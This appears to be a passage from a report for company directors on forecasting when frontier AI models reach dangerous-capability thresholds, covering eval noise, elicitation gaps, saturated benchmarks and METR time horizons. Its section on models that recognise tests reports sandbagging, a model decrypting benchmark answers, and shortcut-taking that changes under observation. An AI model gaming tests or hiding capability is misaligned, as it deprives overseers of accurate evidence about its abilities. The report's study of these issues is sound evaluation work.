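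Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in October 2024. It still called a precise margin an aspiration, but said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large it should be. The company kept the fourfold step as a trigger for full testing. It also kept a trigger based on calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, but lengthened the interval from three months to six.

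Anthropic knew its own training compute and could test its models whenever it liked, so it was better placed than any outsider to make the method work. More data of that kind would have helped it estimate the growth rate, but not the dangerous level. Without knowing that level, nobody can say whether a test triggers the alarm at a sixth of it or at half.

### Putting the threshold on the scale

The invented company chose 75% on test C as its threshold, but there is no statistical basis for that figure. If the real danger begins at 65%, the threshold is at about 166 and the lead time is 5.3 months, which is too short. If it begins at 85%, the threshold is at about 177 and the lead time is 14.9 months. Disagreement over the threshold therefore moves the date about as much as all the uncertainty in the first simulation.

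Real thresholds are mostly written in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, for example, applies one to models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use certain weapons. The company says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised an earlier version of the policy on similar grounds. In that version, only the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research had a precise number, and Anthropic did not explain how it would measure it.

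The whole industry has this problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question. It also explains why companies base their thresholds on capability. Training compute is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly. A threshold set on the risk itself, such as a yearly probability of mass casualties, would be the most direct, but companies lack the historical data to estimate that risk.

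In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to derive threshold scores from harm. For each kind of attack, they estimate the yearly harm with and without AI by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance of success and the harm from each success. The difference is the extra harm that AI causes. A company that has decided how much extra harm is too much could then work back to the benchmark score at which a model would cause it.

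Working back from a level of harm to a test score is difficult because harm does not rise in proportion to scores. An attacker usually has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In a five-stage attack, if a model raises the chance at every stage from 60% to 80%, the overall chance rises from 8% to 33%. A moderate gain on a test of single stages could therefore mean about four times as many successful attacks.

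For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues had some evidence, including an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion), but they chose the attack volumes and success rates themselves, as illustrations. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any defensible number. They also point out that the harm depends on who can use the model, since vetted customers pose less risk than a public that can download it and remove its safeguards. A threshold based on harm must therefore be set at a different point on the scale for each kind of release.

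For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on the rate of progress, and Anthropic does so in part. The threshold is then itself a slope, so the formula for lead time no longer applies. A company can also judge that it has met such a threshold before any model has. A day before its November announcement to investors, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that the announcement and the system card can both be true.

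Many thresholds compare models with novices or experts, but human ability may be hard to place on the same scale as AI ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, places tiers of human expertise on Epoch AI's scale, but calls a single axis for humans and AI "arguably quite objectionable" because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. A model that matches human experts on such a scale might be far better than them at recalling facts and much worse at reading a photograph of a failed experiment.

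A company that can't defend a specific threshold score can still forecast when its models will reach a stated score on a named test, as long as it tells directors that this is what the date means. Costa argues that any dated forecast is a claim about a particular set of tests and methods. The company can also put bounds on the threshold. Suppose that, in trials with beginners, a model scoring 158 gives no real help and one scoring 168 clearly helps. If the company's best model scores 160 and scores are rising by 14 points a year, it may already have crossed the threshold, or it may have up to seven months left. If it needs six months to prepare its safeguards, it should start now.

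Anthropic's October 2024 policy was more cautious: the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. Under such a rule, directors need a forecast of when the company's tests will no longer be able to rule out the danger. That date depends on the tests as well as the models, and Anthropic expected that it might come well before a model was demonstrably close to the threshold.

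## How much of a change in score is noise?

The simulated forecasts above assumed a typical error of two or three points in a model's measured capability. The error can be larger on a test with only a few dozen tasks. Part of any change in score from one model to the next is due to chance, and directors need to know how much before they interpret the change as progress.

### Four sources of variation

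Every test contains only some of the tasks its makers could have written, and a different selection would have given a different score. The same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. The grader, often a program or another model, can mark a correct solution wrong. If the company trained the model again from a different random starting point, it would get a slightly different model.

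Repeating a test shows how much the score varies between runs, and reading a sample of transcripts reveals grading errors. But repetition doesn't measure the noise that comes from the choice of tasks, because the tasks stay the same each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises evaluators who measure noise only by repeating a test, because they omit this source.

Variation between training runs is the hardest to measure, since companies are unlikely to train a frontier model twice just to measure it. Testing several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) is a partial substitute that takes less compute than a second training run. When Wang compared two training runs on a coding test, the gap between them was 1.7 times its standard error (its typical error). Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio to 3.5.

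### A test with 35 tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. For a test with n tasks and k runs of each, this gives:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × k)

The standard error of a score is the square root of the sum of two terms, one from the variance between tasks and one from the variance between runs of the same task. The first is large when some tasks are much harder for the model than others, and the second is large when the model often gets different results on the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

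Suppose a model tries 35 hacking tasks once each and solves about half of them. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 35), or about 8.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 17 points either way, from 33% to 67%.

Repeating the tasks reduces the variance that comes from the runs, but not the variance that comes from the tasks. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks, so a third of the variance comes from the tasks and two thirds from the runs. The table uses those proportions.

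| Test | Total runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 tasks, 1 run each | 35 | 8.5 points | ±17 points |
| 35 tasks, 10 runs each | 350 | 5.3 points | ±10 points |
| 35 tasks, 30 runs each | 1,050 | 5.0 points | ±10 points |
| 35 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 4.9 points | ±10 points |
| 350 tasks, 1 run each | 350 | 2.7 points | ±5 points |

Running each task ten times cuts the error by more than a third, but another twenty runs per task barely reduce it further. Using the same 350 runs on 350 different tasks would halve the error again. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using every available task before repeating any. In its example, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than 400 runs spread over 10 tasks.

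Repeating runs also helps less when the model is more consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues ran each question 64 times on GAIA, a test of multi-step reasoning and tool use. On the hardest level, inconsistency between runs made up 70% of the variance for GPT-4o but only 37% for the more capable GPT-5. With the GPT-5 proportions, a 35-task test with an average score of 50% would still have a standard error of 6.7 points after unlimited runs.

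All of this assumes that the tasks are independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked what happens when they aren't. The data were the results of 129 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a fault in open-source software. With 40 tasks drawn at random, scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, close to what the formula predicts. With 40 tasks from only two software projects, the standard deviation was 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks gave a score about as precise as 26 random ones would.

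In a more extreme case, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 250 attempts by the model to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, starting from 50 kinds of crash. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, so the test provides closer to two observations than 250 for judging how the model would do against other software.

### Telling two models apart

If two models take separate 35-task tests and each solves about half, each score has a standard error of about 8.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 8.5 × √2, or about 12 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only if the scores differ by about 23 points or more. A jump like the one OpenAI reported in 2025, from 27% to 76%, would be well above that threshold, but a gain of 15 points would be below it.

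A company can measure a change in score more precisely by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the old model solves 14 of 35 tasks, and the new one solves the same 14 and 7 more, a gain of 20 points. If the company treats the two scores as independent, the 95% interval is 23 points either way, so the gain could be due to chance. If it pairs the results by task, the interval is 13 points either way, so the gain is probably not due to chance. If the new model had solved 12 extra tasks but failed 5 that the old one solved, the gain would still be 20 points, but the paired interval would be 22 points either way. Pairing helps most when successive models tend to fail the same tasks.

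Comparing two models task by task usually lowers the smallest gap in scores that counts as significant. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is roughly the variance of one model's score. With 35 tasks, about half of them solved, and one run per task, pairing lowers the smallest significant gap from 23 points to 17. Averaging repeated runs lowers it further. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the gap at 11 points unpaired, 8 points paired, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. To make paired comparisons, a company has to keep the task-level results of its old models or be able to run those models again.

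If a measured gap must reach 17 points to count as significant, the test will miss a true gap of 17 points about half the time. Such misses are serious in an early-warning system, so it is better to ask how large a true gap must be for the test to catch it 80% of the time. In Miller's example with 198 questions, that gap is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. On the same assumptions, the gaps for a 35-task test would be about 32 and 18 points.

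Larger tests avoid most of this noise. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Each model tried each of the 1,507 tasks once. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for the 16-point gap is about 3 points either way, even without pairing the results by task. With the same scores on only 35 tasks, the interval would be about 20 points either way.

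### Agent runs, computers and graders

Agent tasks add further variation because an early choice affects everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models, repeating the whole test ten times under each set of conditions. The lowest and highest scores under identical conditions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at the setting that should in theory make a model's output fully repeatable. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, results varied most on long tasks that span several applications and least on simple ones.

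The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack is a long task of this kind. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. The 95% intervals for their success rates are 11% to 60% and 6% to 51%, so the results are almost no evidence of which model is the better attacker.

A score also depends on how evaluators count repeated attempts. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. An attacker who can retry would care most about the 52.9%. A trend can use any of the three measures, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

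Some errors stay the same however often the company repeats the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and the least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Faulty tasks can distort scores more. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, were broken. If nobody could pass those tasks, a perfect model would score about 70%, and its developer might think that progress had stalled.

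Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1 of its test, after which no task remained unsolved. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the fixes, lists one combination of model and software whose score rose by 12.1 points. A trend line that joined scores from the old and new versions without adjustment would show this rise as new capability.

### A perfect score on Cybench

The same thing happened on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges, and Anthropic ran 35 of them on Mythos Preview because of infrastructure constraints. The model made ten attempts at each challenge and succeeded in all 350. Three other models made 30 attempts at each. Anthropic warned that their scores might differ from the ones it had published before, because it had found that the grader had rejected some successful solutions.

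The unequal number of attempts makes little difference, as the table above shows for ten and thirty runs. The grading errors matter more because they made the affected models look weaker than they were, so a trend through the uncorrected scores would have risen too steeply up to Mythos Preview.

For a perfect score on 35 tasks, the usual formula for the standard error gives √(1 × 0 / 35) = 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula also understates uncertainty at less extreme scores. In simulated tests with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which covers the true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed score. For a perfect score on n tasks, the 95% Wilson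 interval runs from n / (n + 3.84) to 100%, so with 35 tasks it starts at 90%.

The calculation uses the 35 challenges rather than the 350 attempts because repeated attempts at one challenge add little evidence about other challenges. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. The 350 successes leave very little doubt that Mythos Preview can solve these 35 challenges. On similar challenges, its true success rate could be 90%, or somewhat lower if challenges from the same competition resemble one another. Cybench doesn't measure success against a defended company network.

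A perfect score also sets no upper limit on the model's ability. On the invented scale from the previous section, with a steepness of 0.1, a success rate of at least 90% places a model at least 22 points above the test's difficulty, but the model could be 30 or 60 points above it. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about frontier models.

### Scores close to a threshold

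In the fictional example from the first section, a score of 60% on Cybench required stronger security. A model that solved 21 of 35 challenges would score exactly 60%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 74%. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that decisions should rest on probabilities. It gives the example of a 25% threshold, where hardly anyone would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous.

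Luettgau and colleagues use hierarchical Bayesian modelling to analyse all the results together. The method groups repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas, and uses the results from each group to refine the estimates for the others. For example, a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another, especially if the second has few results. Luettgau and colleagues designed the method to work with fewer than 20 data points per test. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares it with three alternatives and finds that it gives the most stable estimates on an agent test.

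Sharing information between groups requires the analyst to state more assumptions in advance. It also pulls an unusual result towards the rest. This helps if the result is a fluke, but if a model really has made a sudden jump in one area, the estimate will understate it, which is a drawback for early warning. A company using this method should therefore show directors the raw score as well.

### A trial with 153 beginners

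Trials with people come closer to the real threat, but they are much less precise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, from June to August 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a participant belonged to.

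The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models' effect may therefore have been anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

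Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results slightly favoured the models, with the AI group ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled all five laboratory tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team added that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

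Whether this is reassuring depends on how much help would be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uplift studies are too small, and that researchers should stop reporting "no significant difference" as if it showed safety. It recommends that each study have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and test whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. The paper's example of an effect that matters is a fivefold increase in performance. The interval in this trial excludes an increase that large, but this is less reassuring for a company that would worry about a doubling.

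The imprecision is worse for a trend. If a second trial had an equally wide interval, its ratio would have to be more than five times the first for chance to be an unlikely explanation. By contrast, OpenAI's 350 virology questions measure a model's score to within about 5 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and using trials only for spot checks. That would save time, but someone would first have to run enough trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and each trial would add its own uncertainty.

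### A slope through five to eight models

The invented company in the previous section had a trend of 14 points a year and a best model 11 points below the threshold, which gave a lead time of 9.4 months. Suppose it fitted that trend to five or eight models, finished at three-month intervals. The table shows how random scatter around the line affects the slope and, if the company knows its current level exactly, the lead time. A 35-task test with one run per task would produce a scatter of 3.4 points near a score of 50%, if each model faced a fresh set of tasks.

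| Models | Typical scatter | 95% interval for the slope (points a year) | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 points | 6 to 22 | 6 to 22 months |
| 8 | 2 points | 11 to 17 | 8 to 12 months |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 0.3 to 28 | 5 months to more than 30 years |
| 8 | 3.4 points | 9 to 19 | 7 to 15 months |

With five models and the larger scatter, the company can barely tell that its models are improving. Adding three more models helps a great deal, partly because the series then covers almost two years instead of one. But the company then has to assume that the pace has been constant, and the older models may be weak evidence about current progress. Anthropic admits in the Mythos Preview system card that its trend line for general capability rests on a small number of data points.

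Giving every model the same tasks reduces the noise in score changes between models, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the scores in the same direction. Scores still vary between runs, and their distance from the threshold still depends on which tasks the company chose.

The newest result affects the estimated lead time most, because it changes both the slope and the current level. If the last of the five models scores 3.4 points too high by luck, and the others lie exactly on the line, the estimate falls from 9.4 months to about 5.5. If it scores 3.4 points too low, the estimate rises to about 15 months. A company that needs six months to prepare would start at once in the first case but might wait most of a year in the second. It should therefore retest its newest model on additional tasks before giving directors a date.

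## How far can scores understate what a model can do?

Repeating a test or adding tasks to it reduces random error, but doesn't correct for weak elicitation, such as giving the model too little computing power or leaving out a useful tool on every attempt. Weak elicitation biases scores downwards, and every repeat under the same conditions contains the same error.

Suppose a model could solve 65% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, but solves only 50% because the testers stop each run too early. With 35 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is 33% to 67%, which is wide enough to include 65%. With 350 tasks, the interval narrows to 45% to 55%, so the result is more precise but the interval excludes the model's true success rate.

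### What the gap does to a forecast

The invented company's best measured score rose from 146 to 160 over the past year. At that rate, the lead time to its threshold of 171 was 9.4 months. The table shows the true lead time for elicitation gaps of several sizes, with the gaps given in points on the same scale.

| Gap a year ago | Gap now | True slope (points a year) | True lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
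| 0 | 0 | 14 | 9.4 months |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 6.0 months |
| 1 | 4 | 17 | 4.9 months |
| 7 | 4 | 11 | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 16.5 months |

If the gap is constant, the measured slope is correct, but the true crossing date is earlier than the forecast, by 3.4 months in this example. If the gap has grown, the true trend is also steeper than the measured one, so the crossing date is even earlier. If the gap has shrunk, part of the measured rise came from better testing. In the last row, the testers have closed the gap completely, and the company's forecast is about seven months too early.

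A constant gap between a model's score and its full ability does no harm if the company set its threshold using the same restricted test. Suppose a trial showed that a model scoring 171 on that test gave beginners dangerous help. A later model with the same score would probably be about as dangerous, whatever either could do with a larger budget. But the scores are no longer comparable if newer models have more hidden ability than older ones, as they did in recent cyber tests.

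### Larger computing budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, a model may use on each attempt at a task. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The longer runs cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

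A tight token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. No model AISI tested completed its 32-step attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A low limit therefore stops models from finishing the hard tasks that matter most for early warning.

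AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher limit also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

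If a company considers a 40-hour horizon dangerous, its models would reach it in about 17 months if their horizon is now 2 hours and doubles every four months, but in less than four months if it is now 14 hours and doubles 60% faster. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is an estimate beyond the longest task in AISI's suite in May, which was 12 hours.

The effect is much smaller on some other tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They raised each budget well above its usual level and let the models submit many answers. The table gives the average gains.

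| Benchmark | Usual and raised budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
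| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

Larger token budgets brought only small gains on the two software tests, partly because the starting budget was already large. AISI found that going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual small budget.

The gains from repeated submissions are based on a model's best answer, and in half the runs the model learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback, since an attack either works or fails. A beginner growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step went wrong, so the 25-point gain is less relevant to biology.

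A company also has to decide which attackers' budgets its test should represent. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could do, while results at low budgets indicate what attackers with less money could do. Token prices are falling, so an attack that only a government could afford at the time of the test may be affordable to a criminal gang a year later.

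### Techniques that arrive after training

Developers can also improve a trained model with new techniques, such as giving it a web browser or having a second model pick the best of many answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Most techniques matched a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Each estimate applies only to particular benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues had limited confidence in any single figure because they relied on other researchers' published results.

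Larger training runs and better algorithms account for a factor of about 12 in the 35-fold yearly growth of effective compute described earlier. At 12-fold growth a year, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress and a twentyfold gain about fifteen. A single technique discovered after the tests could have used up most of the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for this reason.

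The software that connects a model to a test can make a large difference to its score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, quotes two results for that model on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments. The model scored 63%, and the same model scored 99% with a new adapter.

Companies have missed such gains in their own safety tests. In 2024 Anthropic said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces several answers and the testers keep the best. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that late in its evaluation process it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

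Outside testers have even less chance to fix problems, because companies often give them days rather than weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and the safety lab Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers could debug their software and rerun failed tests. Directors should treat results from such short tests as lower bounds on what a model can do.

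Trials in which people use a model can also understate its ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model.

Safeguards on a released model can also lower its scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the model refused some test questions when testers used it through Anthropic's API. The testers could either send those questions to an older model or record them as failures. If refusals count as failures, scores can fall when a company tightens its filters, even if the underlying model has improved.

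### When models solve every task

A test also understates ability when it has too few hard tasks, because scores flatten near the top of the range. On the invented test C, a model at 190 would score about 95% and one at 205 about 99%, so 15 points of progress would add only 4 percentage points.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports on six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI could tell that the time horizon had risen sharply but had little basis for an upper estimate.

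AISI knew that its limit understated what the models could do. It kept the limit because without it success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI would have needed harder tasks to estimate the trend without the limit.

Models have also reached the top of other tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI turned to a newer internal test, partly because it was concerned that the model might have met similar material in training. For AI research, Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests. Anthropic then had to rely on looking for acceleration in past trends, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and on asking staff for their impressions, which it called "inherently subjective". Three months later, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests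 were fully saturated and that he saw no sign of a fix.

Harder tests take time to write, and a company that waits until its old ones are saturated may have no reliable series of scores just as it approaches a capability threshold. It could instead start work on a replacement when its best model scores above, say, 70% on the current test, which would leave time to link the old scores to the new ones.

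### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Deliberate underperformance, called *sandbagging*, would be a particularly difficult bias to detect because more attempts or a larger budget might not reveal it.

The evidence that models recognise tests is strong. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

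Two experiments suggest that the direction varies. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

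Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but success rose when the model was told the test's real purpose and fell when it was told a wrong one.

Both experiments measured conduct rather than ability, so neither shows that models hide dangerous capabilities. But they do suggest how a score could understate a model's capability without any deception. A model that mistakes a hacking test for a test of obedience might hold back and score lower.

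A model that recognises a test can also score higher because of it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model realised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and decrypted the answers. A company can't assume that every score is a lower bound on what the model can do unless someone has read the transcripts.

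In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no instances of sandbagging. OpenAI reported in its own card that month that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to do so. These findings are compatible, since Anthropic's concerns what a model did unprompted and OpenAI's concerns what a different model could do under pressure. Still, OpenAI's result makes a clean monitoring record less reassuring. In a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that readers should interpret an absence of observed failures alongside its findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

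### One score for the trend, another for the threshold

A company should report both a score obtained under the same test conditions every time, to show the trend, and the highest score that testers can obtain, to inform threshold decisions.

To measure the trend, the company keeps the tasks, tools, prompts, budget and grader the same, as AISI does in its 2.5-million-token series. But as newer models gain more from extra computation, testing at a fixed low budget captures less of their improvement. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets, over a wide range. If the trend is steeper at the top of that range, the company should use the steeper slope in its forecast.

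To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, testers use the largest budget and best methods available. OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort. It also counts refusals of some dangerous requests as successes, to get a conservative upper bound on capability. In its automated biology tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from several checkpoints, including versions without safeguards.

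Taking the highest of several scores introduces a small upward error. If four equally capable checkpoints each have an independent random error of 3 points, the best of them will score about 3 points too high on average. This is acceptable near a threshold, because the error is on the side of caution. It would make a trend misleading, though, since testing more checkpoints would raise the line even if the models were no more capable.

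Even the best-effort score needs an allowance for methods that nobody has found yet. A company can estimate one by retesting an old model with new methods. Suppose last year's model scored 147 with the best methods of the time and scores 150 with today's. Testers missed at least 3 points last year, so the company adds 3 points to this year's best-effort score of 164:

lead time = (threshold − best-effort score − allowance) / slope = (171 − 164 − 3) / 14 = 0.29 years

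That is about 3.4 months, compared with 9.4 months from the fixed test alone. The retest also corrects the slope. The old best-effort scores imply a rise of 17 points in a year, from 147 to 164, but 3 of those points came from better testing. (Pimpale and colleagues make a similar split when they forecast capabilities separately for low and high elicitation.)

An allowance based on old models may be too small. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. In the FrontierMath runs, the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra computation sooner than most of the later ones. If a new method would add 3 points to last year's model but 8 to this year's, the invented company has already crossed its threshold.

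## Which outside trend series can a company compare itself with?

A company that tests only its own models may have just five or eight data points, and the people who plot them work for the executives who want to release the next model. Outside organisations publish trends that go back further and include rivals' models, and they gain nothing from a release. If a company's own scores rise by 8 points a year while an outside index rises by 14, directors have reason to ask whether its models are really improving more slowly or its testers are missing something.

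An outside series is mainly useful for checking the slope of a company's own trend. The company can't use the series to measure how far it is from its own capability threshold, because outsiders use different tests.

### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon as a way to express a model's ability in human terms. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

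chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and s is how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. If s is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR times have about five years' experience on average but no prior knowledge of the project. An hour on this scale is therefore closer to an hour's work by a new contractor than by an established employee. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on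 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR published its latest update on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is still roughly 3.6 months.

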